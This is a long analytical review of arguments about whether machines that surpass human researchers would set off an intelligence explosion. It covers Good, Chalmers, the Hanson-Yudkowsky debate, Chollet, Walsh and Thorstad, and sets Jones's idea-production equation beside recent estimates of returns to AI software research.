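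By November 2026, some forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent. He uses "superintelligence" for AI that can fully automate AI research, whereas AI Futures Project reserves the word for a much higher level, so forecasts of superintelligence may refer to different thresholds.

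Reaching one milestone does not guarantee the next. In some of AI Futures Project's simulations, machines take over AI research and superintelligence follows within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and the machines need more computing power to reach superintelligence.

The final table groups the thresholds by the reading of Good's definition each is closest to, though the fit is often loose. For example, a superhuman AI researcher replaces the researchers at one company and need not design chips, while AI Futures Project's superintelligence is again measured against the best individuals, as in Good's definition.

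| Closest reading | Threshold | What the machines must match or surpass |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far surpass every person at every intellectual activity |
| Individual | Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Individual | Artificial superintelligence (AI Futures) | Surpass the best people by a wide margin at virtually all cognitive tasks |
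| Collective | Hall's machine community | Match the scientific community |
| Collective | Bostrom's civilization baseline | Match all present-day humanity combined |
| Collective | PASTA | Do all the human work needed to advance science and technology |
| Design-only | Solomonoff's Milestone F | Match the computer science community |
| Design-only | Solomonoff's Milestone G | Surpass the computer science community many times over |
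| Design-only | Automated coder | Match one AI project's coding staff |
| Design-only | Superhuman AI researcher | Match one AI project's researchers, as if all were as skilled as the best |
| Design-only | Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpass the project's best researcher by a wide margin |
| None | Solomonoff's Milestone E | Come close to one person's ability in certain fields |
| None | Bostrom's human baseline | Match a typical adult with modern tools |
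| None | Bostrom's crossover | Contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does |

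## 2008 to 2024: whether greater intelligence yields more invention

A machine could be more intelligent than any person and still add little to invention, if the extra intelligence did little to improve its designs. Good did not consider this possibility, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued about it since 2008. Some expect a more intelligent mind to find designs that people never would. Others think invention depends mostly on how many inventors there are, what tools they have and how much they can learn from each other.

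### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument using three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
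2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Chalmers added the condition that nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. A nuclear war might stop them, or they might decide not to build any. He thought a lack of motivation was the most likely obstacle.

He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on an "extendible method", his term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original.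 Machine learning looks more extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

The third premise contains Good's chain of machines. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. If that advantage lets it design a successor that exceeds its own intelligence by at least as much, and every later machine can do the same, the chain eventually reaches AI++. This assumes the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

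The thesis only has to hold until machines reach AI++. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, that takes 49 steps. Chalmers also allowed the thesis to apply only to machines of a certain kind, as long as people can build the first one.

Chalmers's version refers to a machine's "creator," but when thousands of people build a machine, its creator is the whole group. His version therefore still depends on Good's unstated premise that outdoing one designer is enough to outdo a community.

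Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence. It needs some ability, such as programming, that grows when machines use it to build their successors. Growth in that ability must also improve others, such as scientific ability. If better programmers build still better programmers but are no better at chemistry, programming ability will explode while chemistry continues much as before. Even then, the machines might be able to build a separate system that is good at chemistry.

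### Steady and shrinking steps

The proportionality thesis matters because machines could keep improving forever without becoming much more intelligent. The table below shows two series that start at 100, and in both the first machine improves on its designer by 10 percent. In the steady series, every later machine also improves on its designer by 10 percent. In the shrinking series, which uses Chalmers's figures, each later gain is half the previous one: 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on.

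| Generation | Steady steps | Shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 119.9 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

Every machine in the shrinking series is more intelligent than its designer, but none reaches 122. Good's claim that each machine could design a better one is true of both series, so it cannot by itself support his conclusion.

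The computer scientist Toby Walsh used a similar series to argue against an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he concluded that if each gain is half the previous one, a system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. This holds only if the first gain is no more than half the starting level. If the first machine is twice as intelligent as its designer and the gains then halve, the limit is three times the designer's intelligence. A bounded process could still be dangerous if its first few steps were large.

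An unbounded process can also be too slow to matter. If the first generation gains 10 percent in intelligence, the second 10/2 percent, the third 10/3 percent and so on, intelligence eventually passes any level, but it takes about 620 generations to double. Forecasters therefore need to know how fast the gains shrink, as well as whether they shrink.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised the shrinking series as an objection to Chalmers's third premise. Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries, that his argument defines each step as at least a fixed size. This answers the objection logically, but it doesn't show that machines can keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers accepted that whether they can is the key issue, and was disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it.

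### Turing and the average person

Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might therefore lead to breakthroughs that raise the next machine's intelligence by much more than 10 percent.

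Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that one moment in history cannot show what will happen over a long series of improvements. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, so they are weak evidence about a chain of designers.

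These are strong objections. Chalmers can avoid confusing intelligence with design ability by discussing only design ability, but he then has no evidence that a small increase in design ability leads to a machine whose own design ability is proportionately greater. The example shows at most that unusual ability sometimes has very large effects.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody that makes the same gap easier to see. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people would expect one. As Chalmers noted, a teacher who is 10 percent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and a pupil's brain has limited capacity. Designing machines may be different,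 because a designer can give its successor more memory and computing power. But that has to be shown separately, since the two arguments have the same form.

### One clever system or thousands of small insights

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for such rapid self-improvement.

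Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve one another in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was that of the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

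Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart. He wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If machine intelligence develops the same way, no single system will get far ahead, because most of the insights it needs will come from elsewhere.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools differed crucially from an AI because they helped the team but left the engineers' brains the same. He argued similarly that natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but its products rarely changed how natural selection worked. When one did, as with sexual reproduction, evolution entered a new era. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be able to improve its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky expected its progress to be flat below some threshold and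 explosive above it.

Hanson replied that this theory fits the past poorly. As Hanson read it, the theory implied that the largest accelerations came with natural selection and human culture, and that later inventions such as writing and science brought much smaller ones. But farming and industry raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans did, and writing and science did not seem to explain those increases. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. Hanson guessed that industry began when economies became large enough to support networks of specialists, and that scientific thinking alone had not been very useful.

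Yudkowsky in turn doubted that models of economic growth applied, because economists had tested them only on people. Hanson answered that economists already model products that improve, and that parts of an artificial mind would be one more product that firms could buy and sell. He said that how easy those parts are to improve, and how much a better part adds to the whole mind, was "exactly the debate we've been having". Engelbart's failure does not settle that debate, because his tools may have failed either because they needed a larger community or because they could not improve the engineers.

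Later progress in AI gives each side some support. In 2017 a small team at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It was a large advance from a few people, as Yudkowsky's view would allow. But the team published it, other companies adopted it, and thousands of engineers spent years making it work at scale, which is closer to Hanson's view.

### Returns on thinking

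In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast the disagreement as a question about investment: if a machine uses the results of its intellectual work to get a larger, faster or better-designed brain, how much more intellectual work can it then do? He called the answer the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three broad possibilities.

If returns are low, as in Yudkowsky's pessimistic scenario, life goes on much as before even with machines as able as von Neumann. If they are moderate, machines speed up the whole economy gradually, and no single machine contributes more than a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. Hanson had predicted that an economy with machine workers might take between a month and a year to double in size. If returns are high and arrive quickly, one machine can improve itself by rewriting its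 software or obtaining more hardware, without waiting for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. Our ancestors did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence had apparently not become drastically harder to increase. In the debate he also pointed out that human brains are far more powerful than chimpanzee brains, though they are similar in design and only about four times as large.

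Yudkowsky called his summary of the fossil evidence "incredibly oversimplified", and it's hard to conclude much from it. Nobody has a scale for measuring whether the step to *Homo sapiens* was larger or smaller than the one before. Another weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that people also have language and build on what earlier generations learned. If much of our advantage comes from this shared knowledge, the comparison is weaker evidence of what a better brain could achieve alone.

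He also argued that a sudden rise would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. The range between a week and a century is narrow on a scale running from the shortest physical times to the age of the universe, so it would be a coincidence for the length of the rise to fall within it. He admitted that this version of the argument was naive. It treats every power of ten as about equally likely, but training runs take weeks or months and chip factories take years to build, so a process that depends on them is quite likely to take between a week and a century.

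Yudkowsky therefore proposed that each side write its assumed returns as a formula and say which historical observations would contradict it. The two sides would then argue about measurable rates instead of whether to trust economists or analogies with evolution.

### Whether invention belongs to civilization

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a more radical objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, which also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that most of our intelligence is in our civilization. A person of exceptional ability born before writing could not have invented a computer, because nearly everything needed to think of one was missing. Billions of people have worked on hard problems, and none of them has designed anything more intelligent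 than themselves. Chollet concluded that a single machine could not either, and that civilization as a whole improves itself only slowly.

The history of simultaneous discovery supports part of this. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on 14 February 1876. The logician Alonzo Church reached a result equivalent to Turing's on the limits of computation in the same year as Turing, and Konrad Zuse had built a working programmable computer in Germany by 1941. Computers would have been invented without Turing, which weakens Chalmers's comparison.

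But simultaneous discovery shows only that individual inventors are often replaceable, not that ability is unimportant. If one researcher in 1,000 is clever enough to make a certain discovery, a field with 10,000 researchers will have ten such people, and two of them may well make it at about the same time. Raising everyone to their level would give the field 1,000 times as many people who could make the discovery. A list of simultaneous discoveries also cannot include inventions that are beyond every human mind.

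In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study how cultures evolve, argue that new ideas depend heavily on the community and that no particular genius is essential. They attribute most innovations to lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. A community has more of these when it is large and well connected, when people copy one another accurately, and when they differ enough to try different things.

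Some evidence for this view comes from the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, who compared the tools that ten Pacific island societies used to gather food from the sea. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people and five and a half times as many kinds of tool. Ten societies are a small sample, and tool counts measure how much knowledge a community keeps as well as how fast it invents.

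Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of connections from other differences. In one, Muthukrishna and colleagues had students learn to recreate a picture with image-editing software and then leave instructions for the next group. Over ten rounds, students who could learn from five predecessors became more skilled, while those with only one did not. Students in both conditions had similar abilities, so the experiment shows that connections matter when ability stays the same, but not how much a large increase in ability would add. Yudkowsky answered that question bluntly in his debate with Hanson. He suggested telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment, which would not help them because a culture is useful only to minds that can learn it.

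Machines could also have a culture. Some of Chalmers's commentators had argued that intelligence depends on a body or a culture, and Chalmers replied that AI can "simply build them in". Engineers could put a machine in a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Language models already start with much of what people have written, so they do not have to rebuild civilization from nothing. As Solomonoff and Hall had argued, engineers can also copy one capable machine to create a large community.

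Such a community could be very large, and its members could pass on what they learned with perfect accuracy. Muthukrishna and Henrich's theory suggests that both should speed up invention. The community's weakness would be a lack of variety, as it was for Hall's community of copies. Chollet's objection is therefore strong against a single machine that meets only the individual reading of Good's definition, but much weaker against a large and varied population of machines.

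### Walsh's other objections

Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years of 2016. He doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, and he gave several reasons besides shrinking gains.

One objection is that speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster, or a machine with a dog's abilities, is still unlikely to play chess, though a faster engineer can finish more designs. Chalmers suggested that speed and numbers could take machines most of the way to AI++ even if their reasoning were hardly better than ours. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. The example is not fully convincing, because most of the people on that project built and ran plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and a second of brilliant thought would not have replaced those plants.

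Walsh also objected that human intelligence is not a special point on the scale. Even if people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it may not be intelligent enough to start an explosion. He is right, and the intelligence needed could also be below human level. Chalmers allowed that a system far below human level might start the process if it was good at improving itself, though he thought people were the clearest example of designers who could start it.

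Walsh considers one of the strongest arguments to be that performing a task is different from improving one's ability to perform it. A system that learns to recognise speech does not become better at designing learning algorithms as a result. In 2016 deep learning was advancing quickly, but people were making all the improvements to its algorithms. People also find it much easier to get better at one task than at learning in general.

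The distinction is sound but weakest for programming. A learning algorithm is software, so a machine that becomes a better programmer may also become better at writing the next learning algorithm. This overlap now exists in language models that write code. They still have to find changes that improve the algorithm, which good programmers often fail to do.

Walsh also argued that physical laws restrict every machine, and he saw little reason to assume that the highest possible intelligence is far above ours. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum. Neither has direct evidence, but Chalmers's guess seems more likely, since a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

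Some problems also become harder much faster than computers improve. If every extra component doubles the work of finding the best design, a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more components. Engineers usually settle for good designs rather than perfect ones, which makes this limit less serious. Walsh acknowledged that rules of thumb often work well on problems that are very hard in the worst case, but he added that their quality has limits too.

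The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered Walsh's arguments one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He reached similar conclusions but thought an explosion more likely than Walsh did.

### How much growth an explosion needs

Thorstad accepted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might approach the human level. He focused on how fast their intelligence would then have to grow. If it grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

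Thorstad thought claims like this needed far stronger evidence than anyone had provided. Rapid growth often ends. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

This objection is a serious problem for Bostrom, who argued that machines would probably become superintelligent within minutes to years. Chalmers's argument requires much less. A thousandfold increase over 20 years would fit within the decades Chalmers allowed for the step from AI+ to AI++, though it would be too slow for many accounts of an intelligence explosion.

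Thorstad gave four specific reasons for doubt. The first three were that good ideas become harder to find, that some step in the process may be hard to speed up, and that computers will run into physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms. Fourth, he argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains.

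The last point depends partly on the scale used. Ord noted that a linear rise in chess ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a better measure, but also asked them to explain why gains on it should bring proportionate gains in design ability. This demand is fair, because a chess program can get much better at chess without getting any better at designing chess programs. Neither ratings nor odds therefore measure the design ability that Good's argument depends on.

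Thorstad also examined Bostrom's reasons for expecting machines to become easier to improve as they become more capable. Bostrom asked readers to suppose that constant effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, roughly in line with the history of computer chips. If so, each doubling took the same effort as the last, even though it added twice as much capacity. But the effort put into improving chips had grown greatly over the period, so Thorstad concluded that improvement had been getting harder.

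Bostrom had also suggested that a machine might improve rapidly by absorbing roughly the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answered that humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it. He overlooks that no single person has read it all. If many inventions are new combinations of existing ideas, a machine with knowledge of every field might find combinations that specialists miss. But language models have now been trained on far more text than any person could read, and that alone did not set off an intelligence explosion.

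Research productivity declines partly because researchers must spend longer learning what others already know, a problem machines might escape. Thorstad granted this but argued that the easiest discoveries run out no matter who is looking. Several economic models of explosive growth already include declining research productivity. In those models, growth can still accelerate if machines add to the research effort faster than the remaining ideas become harder to find.

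## 2017 to 2025: whether machine inventors multiply faster than ideas become harder to find

The economic models that allow for declining research productivity build on an equation that the American economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995. The equation sets growth in research effort against the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers now use it to estimate whether AI could keep accelerating its own development.

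### Jones's equation

In a simplified form, the equation is:

g = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here *g* is the percentage growth rate of technology, *A* is the level of technology, and *R* is research input, the total effective contribution to invention from people, machines and equipment. All three start at 1, so a *g* of 2 means technology is growing at twice its original rate.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much growth increases with research input. If λ were 1, doubling research input would double growth. At 0.6, doubling input multiplies growth by only 2^0.6, or about 1.52, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. In the earlier example, each doubling of staff multiplies output by 1.7, which implies a λ of about 0.77.

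The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research input stays the same, growth halves once technology has improved fourfold. If λ is 0.6, restoring growth to its original rate would then take about 3.2 times as much research input.

Jones was correcting a model by the economist Paul Romer. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho point out in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that Romer's 1990 model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. In that case, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Solomonoff's 1985 equations treated the price of computing in the same way. Jones objected that rich countries had hired far more researchers since the 1950s without growing any faster.

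### Machines that exactly match human inventors

Suppose machines arrive that together invent exactly as much as all people do, as the collective reading of Good's definition requires. If people keep inventing, research input doubles. With λ at 0.6, growth immediately rises to 1.52 times its previous rate. Growth then slows because the remaining problems get harder while the number of inventors stays the same.

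In the table, technology initially grows by 10 percent a year, β is 0.5, and the numbers of people and machines stay fixed.

| Years after the machines arrive | Growth with people only | Growth with people and machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Growth falls back to 10 percent in less than seven years. The machines leave technology permanently ahead of where people alone would have taken it, but never by more than a factor of about 2.3. Exactly matching human inventive capacity therefore brings a one-off gain. With Romer's values, growth would double and stay doubled, but it would not rise again.

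The result is similar if the human research community is growing. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if the extra research exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which happens when:

growth of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth of research input

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, technology grows by 4.8 percent a year if the number of researchers rises by 4 percent a year. Doubling research input once speeds up growth temporarily, but it then returns to 4.8 percent. Growth stays higher only if the number of inventors keeps rising by more than 4 percent a year.

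### Machines that multiply as they improve

The number of machines need not stay fixed, since more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them. In the simplest case, research input rises in proportion to the quality of the software, so *R* equals *A*. The equation becomes:

g = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth now rises as technology improves if λ ÷ β is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns parameter *r*, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

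With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 7 percent, so the next doubling takes about 7 percent less time. If λ is only 0.4, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent more time than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same condition and assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. The two cases then develop as follows.

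| Software quality | Time taken, r = 1.2 | Next doubling, r = 1.2 | Time taken, r = 0.8 | Next doubling, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 months | 0 | 4.5 months |
| About 1,000 | 2.8 years | 2.3 months | 5.2 years | 9 months |
| About 1 million | 4.2 years | 1.1 months | 15.7 years | 18 months |
| About 1 billion | 4.9 years | 17 days | 36.6 years | 3 years |
| Infinite | 5.6 years | None | Never | None |

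The two processes are hard to tell apart at first. With *r* at 1.2, the first three doublings take 4.5, 4.2 and 3.9 months. With *r* at 0.8, they take 4.5, 4.8 and 5.2 months, a difference that normal variation in the pace of research could easily hide. Even though each doubling takes longer when *r* is 0.8, software still becomes a thousand times as good in just over five years.

The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ were 0.12 and β were 0.1, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take only 1.4 percent less time than the last. Growth would then become infinite after about 27 years instead of 5.6.

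A real process would stop accelerating well before growth became infinite, because rounds of improvement cannot keep getting shorter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time for each round of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. He concludes that recent models borrowed from economics make such growth look easier than it is. If training runs kept software from doubling in less than a month, the process with *r* at 1.2 would reach that limit after about 4.4 years. Growth would be exponential from then on, but software would already be more than three million times as good as at the start.

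Software can also improve only so far. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that controls a chip's calculations. If it already uses half of the chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Other parts of AI software have improved many thousandfold and may have much further to go, but as each part nears its limit, further research improves it less and *r* falls.

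### How much harder ideas have become

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, circulated in 2017 and published in 2020, Bloom, Jones and two other economists measured how fast research gets harder in a range of industries, products and firms. For each case, they took a growth rate that measured progress, such as the growth in crop yields, and divided it by the number of researchers behind it. This gave research productivity, or how much growth each researcher produced. They usually estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage.

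Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell sharply almost everywhere they looked. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's Law, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed less than an eighteenth as much to growth. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the growth rate constant. They concluded that steady exponential growth had depended on large increases in research effort.

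This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but it does not show that *r* is below 1. An 18-fold rise in researchers is just over four doublings. Over roughly the same 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times, which puts *r* for chips at nearly 5. For the whole economy, if productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year while research effort doubles every 13 years, *r* is about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but the gains from chip research offset the difficulty several times over. Chips saw no explosion because the number of chip researchers did not rise in proportion to chip density.

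Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether ideas are getting harder to find, because that conclusion depends on measuring progress in percentages. Suppose 100 researchers raise a crop's yield by one tonne per hectare every decade. They add the same amount each time, but their percentage growth falls as the yield rises. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but Jones's equation also covers this case, with λ and β both equal to 1. That makes *r* equal to 1, so if the number of researchers rose in proportion to the yield, growth would be exponential but would not accelerate.

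The choice of cases may also matter. Bloom and colleagues reported only cases where they felt confident they had matched research to results. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but too many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs. The rule was sensible, but it left out inventions that owed much to research in other fields, as modern AI does.

### From chips to software

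In 2023 Tom Davidson used returns to research in a model of AI takeoff, the change from AI that helps with some work to AI that can do nearly all of it. The model covers both hardware and software research, growing investment in computers, and the period when AI can do only part of the research. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), later work has concentrated on software, where progress does not have to wait for new chips.

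Daniel Eth and Davidson took up this narrower question in a 2025 paper, asking whether software progress would accelerate without additional computers once AI had taken over all AI research. They argued that it plausibly would, with *r* somewhere between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for *r* and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also modelled the initial jump in speed when AI takes over and how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

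Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and his colleagues at the research group Epoch AI made in 2024, so the papers are not independent evidence. The group had unusually good data on computer chess. Stockfish, a free chess program, improved fairly steadily between 2013 and 2024, apart from a jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Each version could match earlier ones with less computation.

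Erdil and colleagues compare four ways to estimate *r* from such records. The simplest, which Bloom and colleagues used, is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. The second is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the data. The other two allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps like the one in 2020. One finds the values of λ and β that make the observed record most likely, and the other also uses what researchers believed before seeing the data, which helps when the record is short. For computer chess, the group's central estimate of *r* was 0.83, slightly below the threshold.

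Better statistics cannot make up for a poor measure of research input. For chess, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. In a new field, the first group often grows much faster because it starts tiny. Suppose a program becomes 60 percent more efficient in a year while the number of specialists grows by 80 percent and the wider field by 30 percent. Counting only the specialists gives an *r* of 0.8, while counting the wider field gives 1.8, so the choice of count determines whether the loop appears to accelerate.

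Either count may also leave out an important input, such as the computing power used for experiments. If computing power has grown faster than staff, counting only people understates the growth of research input and overstates *r*.

In many of the cases Erdil and colleagues examined, no measure of research input predicted progress significantly better than assuming that research had no effect. Research does matter, so this result shows how little we can learn from the data about the exact size of its effect. When both staff and software quality rise smoothly for a decade, many different values of λ and β fit equally well.

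Older studies of patents and productivity do not narrow the range much. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85. Its estimates of how existing knowledge affects new discoveries imply a β between −0.44 and 0.98. If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier, and technology would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. That has not happened over the long run, so −0.44 is hard to believe.

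The next table compares estimates of *r* for software, including two from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and two from 2026.

| Source | What the researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Software in several fields | None | 1 to 4 |
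| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training of language models | About 1 | None |
| Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

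Most of the central estimates are at or above 1, which slightly favours acceleration. But only one range lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is just 1.07. Ho and Whitfill do not consider their own high estimate conclusive. They say experts disagree because strong evidence is lacking. Earlier work used flawed data and models, and they want experiments to replace that work.

Experiments could help because the historical record does not show what would have happened with more or fewer researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the staff.

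### The 2026 estimates

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used simple arithmetic to calculate an *r* of about 1, the value it takes when technology and research input grow at the same rate. They relied on an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, so training efficiency triples. The staff of leading laboratories and the computing power available for experiments were also roughly tripling each year.

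The value of *r* depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. One estimate for small models puts that growth at only 1.5-fold a year, which would lower *r* to about 0.4 if research input still tripled. Another, which counts improvements at every stage of development, puts it at tenfold, which would raise *r* to about 2.1. The calculation also assumes that both growth rates were steady, which is more plausible for 2024, when the estimate of efficiency was made, than for 2026, when laboratories were rapidly giving more of their computing power to AI that writes code.

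Even an *r* above 1 guarantees acceleration only if research input rises in proportion to software quality, an assumption that Cunningham and colleagues drop. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, acceleration therefore requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, so that 4.5 points roughly double it.

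They roughly estimate that the actual gain since early 2025 has been 9 percent per point, which they think is probably too high because it comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. At 9 percent, doubling software efficiency raises research productivity by only about half, too little to keep growth accelerating. But they expect the gain per point to increase, so the loop could pass the threshold later.

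Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, published a newer estimate on 27 October 2026. Earlier studies mostly used the computing power needed to train a model. Tadepalli argues that the computing power needed to run it matters more, because this determines how many machine researchers a laboratory can have. The most direct evidence is the prices of openly available models with the same score on a test of graduate-level science. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, these prices imply that the same amount of computing power does about 3.2 times as much work each year as it did the year before.

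That estimate covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the figure to about 2.5 times a year. Research staff multiplied by about 2.4 each year. Comparing the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives an *r* of 1.07, while the price evidence alone gives about 1.36. At 1.07, each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep growth from slowing.

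Tadepalli also objects to treating research input as a single quantity. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It is hard to believe that they would, or that any number of cheap machines would if they could not do the hardest parts of research.

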